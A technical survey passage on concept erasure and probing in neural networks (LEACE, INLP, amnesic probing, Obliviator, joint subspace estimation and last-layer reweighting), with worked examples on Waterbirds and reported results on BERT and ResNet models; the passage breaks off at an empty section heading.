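If two groups have the same average activation, a linear reader that scores each activation also gives them the same average score, because its average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. Squared error and the usual classification loss are convex, so within each group the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. Replacing every score with that shared average therefore never increases the loss, which is why equal averages suffice.

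Equal averages also mean zero covariance. If a concept has the value 1 in a share p of the examples and 0 in the rest, its covariance with the activation is p(1 − p) times the difference of means. So it is enough to make this covariance zero. Let u be the covariance of z with the concept, S the covariance matrix of z, and m the mean of z. For one binary concept, LEACE (short for least-squares concept erasure) replaces each activation with

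z_new = z − u · (uᵀS⁻¹(z − m)) / (uᵀS⁻¹u)

The fraction is a single number for each input. It is proportional to the difference between the best linear prediction of the concept from z and that prediction's average. LEACE multiplies u by this number and subtracts the result from z.

The result is easy to verify. The covariance of uᵀS⁻¹(z − m) with the concept is uᵀS⁻¹u, because u is by definition the covariance of z with the concept. Therefore

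Cov(z_new, concept) = u − u · (uᵀS⁻¹u) / (uᵀS⁻¹u) = u − u = 0

Many other edits also achieve this. Belrose and colleagues proved that, of those that multiply z by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE moves the activations the least in mean squared distance.

A small example shows the difference from ordinary projection. Suppose the concept k is +1 or −1 equally often and appears only in the first coordinate, while an unrelated feature n, with mean 0 and variance 1, appears in both:

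z = (k + n, n)

Here u = (1, 0), and the fraction in the formula equals the first coordinate minus the second, which is k. LEACE therefore removes only k, giving (n, n). Projecting out u would instead give (0, n), which also removes n from the first coordinate.

In the two-coordinate model of Waterbirds, if bird and background are independent, u points along e2 and LEACE sets the background coordinate to its mean. If they are correlated, u also points partly along e1, so erasing the background also removes some of the information about the bird.

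On BERT's activations for the biographies, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the profession classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158. This may be because protection holds on average over a whole dataset, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, so a classifier may still be able to tell men from women among nurses alone. For this reason, they trained each probe on a single profession in some of their experiments.

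### What linear erasure guarantees

After LEACE, no linear reader achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. This holds exactly for the data used to calculate u, S and m, and approximately for new data of the same kind.

The guarantee does not extend to accuracy. Suppose one coordinate of the erased activations is −1 or +1 equally often for land backgrounds. For water backgrounds, it is +1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so the concept is linearly protected. Yet guessing "water" whenever the coordinate is positive is right for 75% of water images and 50% of land images, or 62.5% overall if the two are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes a similar gap for AUROC, which measures how well scores rank examples, since a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the means are equal.

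Nonlinear readers can do much better. If a coordinate is always 0 for land and is −1 or +1 equally often for water, the averages are again equal, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. A reader that squares it can identify the background every time.

If a concept is erased in the middle of a network, the nonlinear layers that follow may also recover it and pass it on in a form that a linear readout can use. Erasing it just before the readout leaves no layers in between to recover it, so the readout can't use the activations to lower its loss on predicting the concept.

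### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned erasure into a test of whether a model relies on a property. They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's activations, let BERT finish its computation and measured how much its word predictions changed.

Almost any large change to the activations will harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. A property counts as used only if removing it does more harm than removing the random directions. In the main experiment, they edited the last layer, and the input included the word that BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

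| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (such as subject or object) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
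| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT seems to use parts of speech but not phrase boundaries when it predicts words, although probes found phrase boundaries more easily than dependency labels. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removing a property, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

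The result for dependency labels is weaker than it looks. The erasure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy should have recovered if the erasure had removed only the label. It returned to at least 92.7% for every other property but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so the erasure must have removed other information too.

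In a second version, BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context. Removing the broad part of speech reduced its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on short grammatical words. On determiners such as "the", it fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. An average over all words would hide this difference. Average accuracy could similarly hide that a classifier uses a correlated feature for only some of its classes.

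Erasing a property from one layer does not keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed a word's broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible to the model, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. So if erasing a property in an early layer leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use the property, or later layers may have rebuilt it.

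The choice of erasure method can also change which layers appear to matter most. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some part-of-speech information readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP affected BERT's predictions most at layer 6, whereas LEACE had a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues argue that INLP's effect is hard to attribute to parts of speech because INLP deletes hundreds of dimensions.

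Later layers can recover a concept erased at an earlier one, so they erased it at every layer, which they call *concept scrubbing*. Changing one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so they worked from the first layer to the last and recalculated the LEACE formula each time. Erasing parts of speech this way in LLaMA 7B, a language model, raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an older method that also guarantees linear erasure but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Using only SAL would therefore have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

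### Completeness and selectivity

The amnesic experiments can go wrong if the erasure leaves some of the property behind or removes something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) measures these two errors separately.

Their test case resembles the problem of a correlated feature. BERT has to fill the gap in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". The intended feature is the subject's number (singular or plural). The number of the noun nearest the gap, here "keys", should not matter. The experimenters intervened on the subject's number and checked what happened to both features.

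They checked with *validation probes*, which they trained on separate sentences where the two nouns' grammatical numbers were statistically independent. A probe for one noun's number therefore could not score well by detecting the other's. They left the correlation in the training data for the intervention probes, because in practice an experimenter may not be able to remove it.

*Completeness* is how closely the validation probe's output for the target property matches the intended result after the intervention. If the aim is to turn singular into plural, the ideal output is 100% plural. An output of 80% plural is 0.2 away, so completeness is 0.8. If the aim is to remove grammatical number altogether, the ideal output is 50% for each value. An output of 80% plural is then 0.3 away, and the largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

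*Selectivity* is how little the validation probe's output for the other property changes. (Hewitt and Liang used the same word for a comparison between a probe's real and control tasks.) Suppose the probe for the nearest noun gives plural a probability of 0.9 before the intervention and 0.6 afterwards. The largest possible change was 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Canby and colleagues combined the two scores into *reliability*, their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, so an intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero reliability.

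The comparison covers six methods. INLP and RLACE remove the concept linearly. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves each activation to the other side of their boundaries, so that a singular subject becomes plural. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack also change the concept's value, by adjusting the activation within a fixed limit until a nonlinear probe's prediction changes. The scores below are for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

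| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, changes the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

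Every method has an adjustable strength. With each one, stronger interventions changed the subject's number more completely but also disturbed the other noun's number. No method scored high on both measures.

The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that the model may represent grammatical number less linearly in its earlier layers, which are followed by many more nonlinear steps. If so, a linear eraser that works just before the readout may be a poor choice in earlier layers.

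In every layer, changing the concept's value was more reliable than removing the concept. AlterRep and INLP use the same probes, so probe quality cannot explain the difference. Canby and colleagues point out that English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural. An activation without grammatical number therefore corresponds to no possible input, and the validation probes had never received anything like it.

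This explanation also raises a doubt about the low completeness scores. Suppose the validation probe assigned a 90% probability to "singular" for every erased activation, whatever the original sentence. Its outputs would contain no information about grammatical number, so the erasure would have succeeded, yet the formula would give a completeness of only 0.2. This way of scoring may account for some of the difference between removal and change.

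More reliable methods generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, as expected if BERT uses the subject's number. The evidence comes from one fairly small model and one task with two binary properties, but it favors changing a feature's value over deleting it for finding out what a model relies on. Erasure remains useful for training a new readout, where the activation doesn't have to resemble one that an input could produce.

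### The cost of nonlinear erasure

Hiding a concept from nonlinear readers is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could encode the concept like an encrypted message, so that no practical method could decode it or find it to erase. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees.

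One early approach mapped the activations into a larger space of nonlinear features and erased the concept linearly there. This prevents linear methods from recovering the concept in the larger space, but nonlinear methods may still recover it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) aims for full statistical independence between the activations and the concept.

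Their method, Obliviator, relies on a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n examples, its estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(K H L H)

K contains the similarity between each pair of activations, L contains the similarity between each pair of concept values, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when examples with similar activations tend to have similar concept values. It would detect the coordinate that is 0 for land and −1 or +1 for water, which LEACE leaves unchanged. With a suitable similarity function, the true value is zero only if the activations and the concept are independent.

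Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. Train a small network to transform the activations so that their HSIC with the unwanted concept falls, while their HSIC with the original activations, and with the task labels if there are any, stays high.
2. Choose new coordinates that make the useful information easier to reach but have zero covariance with the unwanted concept, and use them as input for the next round.

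After every round, Akbari and colleagues trained several nonlinear probes to recover the concept, then recorded the best probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on the main task. They continued until the probes did about as well as always guessing the concept's most common value. The resulting curve shows how much main-task accuracy falls as more of the concept is erased.

On two sets of tweets and the biographies, Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy at predicting the concept to the guessing level, which the earlier methods did not. With the best earlier method, probes could still predict the concept from the activations of a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above guessing. In an unmodified BERT, without task labels, the gap was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator also kept more task accuracy than the earlier methods at every level of erasure. These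 results do not refute the conjecture of Belrose and colleagues, because the tests used a limited set of probes and a different probe might still recover some information about the concept.

The loss of accuracy depended on whether task labels were available and on which model produced the activations. Obliviator removed race from the tweets with little loss when it had task labels, but the loss was larger without them because the method had no direct indication of which information to keep. Erasing gender from the biographies reduced accuracy less with activations from LLaMA than from BERT, and with DeepSeek's activations and task labels the loss was mild even at full erasure. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not necessarily a link between them in the world.

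Obliviator is better suited to building a new classifier than to testing an existing one. Its output is in new coordinates that the model's original readout was not trained to use, so the readout's response to them would be weak evidence of what it normally relies on.

Erasure also reduced task accuracy more when the unwanted concept was more correlated with the task. Akbari and colleagues varied the shares of happy and sad tweets that were written in African-American English. The more the two shares differed, the more sentiment accuracy fell for the same amount of erasure. They attribute this to the sample, which gives a biased estimate of how the two features are related. In the extreme case of perfect confounding, where race and sentiment always agree in the data, any activations that are independent of race in that data are also independent of sentiment, so no eraser, linear or not, could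 remove one and keep the other.

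## Why probes and erasure fail when features are correlated, from 2022

Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE both start by using labelled examples to estimate which direction in the activations carries the unwanted feature. If the intended feature usually accompanies the unwanted one in those examples, the estimated direction contains some of both. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that a probe can mix in the intended feature even when it could classify every example correctly from the unwanted feature alone.

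### A probe that uses more than it needs

One might expect a background probe to use the bird only if that made it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues chose conditions in which it could not:

1. The activation has separate coordinates for the two features, z = (z_m, z_p). On Waterbirds, z_m would hold the main-task feature, the bird, and z_p the unwanted concept, the background.
2. A linear classifier that uses only z_p labels the concept correctly in every training example.
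3. In the examples nearest to that classifier's boundary, z_m also predicts the concept.

They proved that under these conditions a max-margin probe always gives z_m some weight. A max-margin probe is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, approaches the max-margin solution if a linear classifier can separate the data and training continues long enough.

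Four examples show how a max-margin probe for the background can also rely on the bird. Let the first coordinate represent the bird and the second the background. A waterbird in front of a barely visible lake is at (1, 1), and a landbird in front of a large lake is at (−1, 3). A landbird and a waterbird on land have the opposite coordinates, (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The background coordinate alone classifies all four backgrounds correctly, with the nearest examples 1 unit from the boundary. The sum of the coordinates also classifies them correctly, with values of 2, 2, −2 and −2. Dividing by √2, the length of the weight vector (1, 1), puts every example 1.41 units from the boundary. The max-margin probe therefore gives the bird and the background equal weight, although the bird matches the background in only half of the examples.

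The proof tilts the clean probe towards the main-task feature by a small angle θ. In the example, the distance to the nearest points changes from 1 to cos θ + sin θ. For small θ, the cosine falls by about θ²/2 while the sine adds about θ, so a slight tilt increases the margin. Points farther away may move closer to the boundary, but if the tilt is small enough they stay outside the margin.

By the same argument, the main classifier can put weight on the background even when the bird alone is enough to classify every training image correctly.

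Probes on a real network also respond to things that merely accompany a concept. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes an experiment on the activations of a ResNet-50. The researchers trained ordinary probes, each with 50 pictures that contained an object, such as a horse, and 50 that did not. They ran each probe on more pictures without the object until they had 50 false positives. Then they trained a second probe, using no pictures of the object, to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures.

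Across 148 objects, the second probes detected the real object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that share a setting, had a similarity of only 0.44. Synthetic images that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated from the ordinary "car" direction seemed to contain vegetation and road.

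Some of this overlap may be legitimate, since a picture that a probe mistakes for a horse may show a cow, which also has legs and fur. The experiment is therefore better evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee a probe has found the right direction than it is a measure of how much of that direction comes from the surroundings.

### What the projection removes

The two-coordinate model shows how much damage a mixed direction can do. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of examples, as in Waterbirds. Then c averages 0.9 among water backgrounds and −0.9 among land backgrounds, so the difference of means for the background is

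(0.9, 1) − (−0.9, −1) = (1.8, 2)

The model's true background direction is e2, or (0, 1). Scaled to length 1, the estimate is (0.669, 0.743), which is nearly halfway between the background and the bird. Projecting it out leaves only the perpendicular direction, so all that remains of the activation is the number

0.743·c − 0.669·b + noise

The noise still has a standard deviation of 0.5. Where the bird and the background agree, the signal for the bird falls from 1 to 0.074. Where they conflict, it rises to 1.412. A new readout trained on this number classifies about 56% of the agreeing examples correctly, compared with 97.7% for the e1 readout before the erasure. The damage depends on how strongly the features were correlated in the data used to estimate the direction:

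| Share of examples where b = c | Signal for c where they agree | Accuracy where they agree | Accuracy where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 60% | 0.784 | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 80% | 0.343 | 75.4% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 0.074 | 55.9% | 99.8% |

The new readout still relies on the background, but in the opposite direction. Because b has a negative weight, a water background now counts as evidence for a landbird. Linear erasure requires this whenever some information about the bird remains. The bird predicts the background in these data, so c covaries with the background, and the number left after erasure can have zero covariance with the background only if a negative amount of b cancels c's covariance.

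This reversal also occurs in real networks. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) applied three linear erasure methods, including INLP and LEACE, to a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The resulting classifiers did much worse on the common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on the rare ones. In one image, the INLP classifier labelled a waterbird as a landbird because of the water behind it.

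LEACE does no better than projection in the two-coordinate model. The direction it removes, u, is proportional to (1.8, 2). Under either edit, any two activations that differ only by a multiple of u become identical, so both edits leave the same number, up to scale. LEACE's formula is exact, but the covariance it removes includes the covariance that comes from the bird. On balanced data, where half the backgrounds match the bird, the estimated direction is e2 and the edit leaves the bird coordinate unchanged.

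INLP uses a probe instead of the difference of means. At 95% agreement, a least-squares probe for the background has weights proportional to 0.46 on c and 0.89 on b, so INLP's first round leaves 0.89·c − 0.46·b plus noise. The sign of this number still predicts the background correctly 77% of the time, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes the activation's only remaining dimension.

Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this sequence. When the probe gives weight to both features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot separate them. If the probe used only the main-task feature, the first projection would damage that feature and leave the concept intact. Further projections keep shrinking the activations and may eventually reduce them to nothing.

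### Classifiers that never used the concept

Their proofs assume a frozen representation with separate coordinates, so Kumar and colleagues also tested trained language networks. To get a classifier that did not use a concept, they trained it only on examples in which the concept had a single value. Erasing the concept should then leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. They used four tasks:

| Data | Main task | Concept to remove |
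|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word, such as "fifteen"? | Sentence length |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words, such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race |

The experiments kept each classifier frozen and ran INLP on data in which the correlation between the concept and the main label varied. On synthetic text, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, at every correlation, but it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, it fell to the level of guessing except when the correlation was zero. On the two tweet datasets, it fell below 60% whenever there was any correlation.

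Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested stopping INLP when main-task accuracy begins to fall, but the classifier may already have changed by then. On synthetic text with 80% agreement, at that stopping point, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 0.25, and the classifier relied more on sentence length than it had before the erasure.

Correlated features undermine amnesic probing, which treats a fall in accuracy after erasure as evidence that the model used the property. In the two-coordinate model, the e1 readout gives the background no weight, but projecting out the direction estimated from the 95% data cuts the readout's overall accuracy from 97.7% to 58%. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the readout used the background.

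Elazar and colleagues' two controls would probably not catch this mistake. In an activation with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with the bird feature, so removing random directions would do little harm and the background would seem important by comparison. Giving the background label back to the model would not help either, because a retrained readout could reach 95% accuracy from that label alone. Accuracy would recover even if the erasure had destroyed the information about the bird.

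A fall in accuracy after erasure could still mean that the model uses the erased property, but to interpret the fall, the experimenter has to know whether the erasure also removed features that correlate with the property. Many features of a word correlate with its part of speech, so BERT's large loss of accuracy when Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information is weaker evidence that BERT uses this information than it first appeared.

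### Adversarial training on correlated data

Training against an adversary has a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under related conditions, an adversary can be equally accurate on two encoders even though only one has removed the concept. The encoder that keeps some of the concept can have a larger margin on the main task, so training may produce that one instead.

To measure the result in practice, they defined a *spuriousness score*. It compares a classifier's accuracy on conflict examples with that of a clean classifier that does not use the concept:

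score = |1 − (accuracy on conflict examples) / (clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

If a classifier is right on 60% of conflict examples and a clean classifier is right on 80%, the first classifier's score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI, though it stayed well above zero, and made no significant difference on either set of tweets. On synthetic text, the score was zero after ordinary training but not after adversarial training. When Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial training to a MultiNLI classifier that was already clean, its score rose as training continued.

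The adversary's accuracy is hard to interpret when features are correlated. If negation words and contradiction go together in 80% of examples, a probe can predict negation with 80% accuracy from activations that no longer encode negation, because they still encode contradiction. On MultiNLI, probe accuracy after adversarial training stopped at about this level. The accuracy of a new probe, which Elazar and Goldberg recommended as a check on erasure, therefore cannot show whether the encoder still carries the concept.

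Kumar and colleagues tested only INLP and adversarial training but conjectured that other probe-based methods would fail in similar ways. They recommended first applying any new removal method to a clean classifier and rejecting the method if the classifier then uses the concept.

### Estimating both features together

The replies to this result try to tell the eraser what to keep. Joint subspace estimation (JSE), the method of Holstege and colleagues, estimates directions for both features at once, on the assumption that they are perpendicular:

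1. Fit two logistic regressions together, one for the background label and one for the bird label. Require their weight vectors to be perpendicular and minimize the sum of their losses.
2. Project out the bird direction and fit both again, until no bird direction remains. The background direction from the last fit is then perpendicular to every bird direction found so far.
3. Keep that background direction, project it out of the original activations, and start again with a new search for bird directions. Stop when no background direction remains.

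INLP accepts a direction for removal if the direction predicts the background better than always guessing the more common value. Holstege and colleagues also require the direction to predict the background better than it predicts the bird. In their example with synthetic activations, INLP removed directions that fail this second test.

In the two-coordinate model, fitting the two probes jointly and keeping them perpendicular finds the right directions, e2 for the background and e1 for the bird. Fitted alone, the background probe would lean towards e1 and the bird probe towards e2. If they must stay perpendicular, the background probe can lean towards e1 only if the bird probe leans away from e2, and vice versa, which loses more accuracy than it gains.

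The method works here because e1 and e2 are perpendicular. If a network's directions for bird and background met at 60 degrees, at least one of the two estimates would be wrong. Holstege and colleagues argue that real features often occupy many dimensions, so it may be possible to find perpendicular parts that still predict each label well. The method also needs conflict examples, because without them the bird and background labels are identical.

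Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers on data with varying degrees of correlation and tested them on data without the correlation. On Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the correlated feature was sex, JSE had higher worst-group accuracy than the other erasure methods. Its advantage was largest when the correlation was strong, although its accuracy fell as the correlation increased. They attribute this drop to estimates becoming more sensitive to noise in a finite sample.

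On MultiNLI, where the correlated feature was "!!" at the end of a sentence, JSE only matched the best earlier methods. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two features overlap in BERT's activations. They also repeated the clean-classifier test, using a BERT model trained only on sentences without "!!", and JSE was the only method that did not reduce its accuracy. JSE can therefore leave a clean model intact but be less effective on a model that has learned to use both features, which is the more important case.

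*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLINCE (also written SPLICE), a linear erasure method that removes all covariance between the activations and the unwanted concept but keeps their covariance with the main-task label unchanged. Of the projections that satisfy both conditions, it picks the one that changes the activations least.

Keeping the covariance does not necessarily preserve the information. In the two-coordinate model at 95% agreement, SPLINCE has to delete the direction (1.8, 2), just as LEACE does, and then rescales what is left to

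(c − 0.9·b) / 0.19 + noise

This equals 0.53·c where the features agree and 10·c where they conflict. The average signal is 0.95 × 0.53 + 0.05 × 10 = 1, as required. But the noise has grown by the same factor, to a standard deviation of 3.5, so a readout is still right on only 56% of the agreeing examples. More generally, a linear readout that can adjust freely does equally well after either of two projections that delete the same directions.

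SPLINCE can still help when the readout can't adjust freely, for example when the later layers of a language model stay fixed. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* reports that the method tends to preserve average and worst-group accuracy better than earlier erasers on short biographies and on a text task when the correlation is high. It also did less damage to the ability to work out whom a pronoun refers to in most of the language models tested. That work leaves open whether keeping the covariance guarantees anything about main-task loss.

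### Balanced and paired examples

Another remedy is to estimate the direction from data in which the features are not correlated. This data can be separate from the training set and much smaller. Fel and colleagues made 64 pairs of bird pictures, which were enough to correct a classifier whose training data had no conflict examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses paired examples to find directions for behaviours in language models.

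However, balancing the labels does not always correct a probe. In the four examples at the start of this section, the bird and the background were already unrelated, yet the max-margin probe weighted them equally. The average activation in those examples is (0, 2) for water and (0, −2) for land, so the difference of means lies exactly along the background coordinate.

### The best detector and the direction of change

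The probe and the difference of means answer different questions, and Fel and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Haufe and colleagues introduced in brain imaging in 2014. A *pattern* is the direction in which the activation moves when the feature changes. A *filter* is the direction from which a linear reader can best detect the feature. If v is the pattern, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and the feature varies independently of everything else, then

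filter ∝ Σ⁻¹v

The difference of means estimates the pattern, while a least-squares probe estimates the filter. They coincide if the activations vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, the filter turns away from directions in which the activations vary for other reasons, because that variation would interfere with detecting the feature.

Suppose the background direction is v = (0.5, 0.866), which is 60 degrees from the bird direction e1, the two features are independent, and the noise is the same as before. The filter is then (0.115, 0.993), almost perpendicular to e1. It detects the background with 96% accuracy, compared with 92% for v, because it responds less to the bird feature.

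But changing the background has no effect on a readout only if the readout is orthogonal to v. A readout with weights (0.993, −0.115) is orthogonal to the filter, the best background detector, yet changing the background from land to water still changes its output by 0.79. Changing the bird changes the output by 1.99, so the readout relies on the background about 40% as much as on the bird. Projecting the filter out of the activations would also leave the background linearly readable.

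Fel and colleagues compared two directions, the difference of means and a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced images, on their perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds. They kept DINOv2 frozen and trained new readouts with a penalty for relying on one of these directions. Worst-group accuracy reached about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the probe.

They also tried a range of directions between and beyond these two. Each maximized

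R² · V^γ

R² is the squared correlation between the feature and the activation's coordinate along the direction, V is the variance of that coordinate, and γ sets how much the variance counts. At γ = 0 only R², the measure of detection, matters, and worst-group accuracy was about 61% with a linear readout and 63% with a nonlinear one. At γ = 1 the direction is the difference of means. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then declined as the direction turned towards whatever varied most in the activations. In a separate experiment with the same frozen network, penalties along the difference of means gave accuracy above 94%, so the accuracy levels depend on the set-up. The comparison covers one network and one dataset, but the algebra predicts the same ordering.

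A fitted probe is often better than the difference of means for a monitor that only has to report whether a feature is present, even if the difference of means is the better choice for reducing a model's reliance on that feature. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compares linear methods for reading biological traits from a network that recognizes individual animals. The difference of means detected an animal's sex considerably less well than the fitted probes, and its AUROC peaked at 0.77.

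The difference of means helps little if the examples are confounded. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also computed it from ordinary photographs, in which cars usually appear with roads. Visualizations of these directions were typically indistinguishable from those of the probes. They got more specific directions by training probes on outlines of the object, so that a probe had to respond where the object was in the picture. Images generated from the resulting "boat" direction contained less water, and those from the "car" direction contained fewer roads. Like pairs of images, outlines show where the feature ends and its surroundings begin, which labels alone do not.

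## Reweighting features the network already has, from 2022

Erasure changes the activations. *Deep feature reweighting*, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, leaves them alone and replaces the readout. Their Waterbirds network had encoded the birds well even though it relied on the background, so they kept everything but the last layer and fitted a new one to data in which the background doesn't predict the bird:

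1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the activation z for every image in a small held-out set.
3. Balance the held-out set by keeping all the images from its smallest group and picking the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from z, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to zero.
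5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The only setting to tune is the penalty strength. Refitting on images the network had already trained on worked less well. This may be because a large network can memorize its few conflict examples, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did with its 56 waterbirds on land. The activations for memorized images may then differ from those for new images.

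The table gives worst-group accuracies on four datasets. CelebA is the blond-hair task that Holstege and colleagues also used, and blond men make up 1% of its photographs. In CivilComments, the model has to recognize toxic comments, and the correlated feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) is Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

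| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Some loss is to be expected, because the correlated feature helps in that mix.

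Image networks often classify by texture where people would use shape, and refitting the last layer only partly corrected this. When shape and texture indicated different classes, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on images with altered textures, which raised the figure to 34.0%, whereas a network trained from scratch on those images reached 81.4%. The refit also cut accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

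### Where the gains of robust training come from

Researchers can also use refitting to compare training methods. If one method beats another only because its last layer weights the features better, the difference should disappear once both last layers are refitted. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison on six image and text datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% for ordinary training and 90.0% for group DRO.

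With the last layer refitted in both cases, the robust methods tested were at most 1 to 2 points better than ordinary training on every dataset. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, so their last layers were probably already close to optimal. Most of the benefit of group DRO therefore seems to come from the last layer rather than from a better representation of the intended feature.

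Pretraining mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer, and got 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%. ConvNeXt, a newer network pretrained on a larger image collection, reached 94.0% without that extra training and 94.3% with it. The larger collection includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so the network had already learned to recognize the birds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a training method improves a network's features.

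A network that wasn't pretrained has fewer useful features for refitting to reweight. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds from random starting weights. Refitting raised its accuracy on conflict examples only from 67.4% to 73.3%. ResNet-18 is smaller than ResNet-50, but Izmailov and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 without pretraining was not competitive on Waterbirds.

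### The refit in the two-feature model

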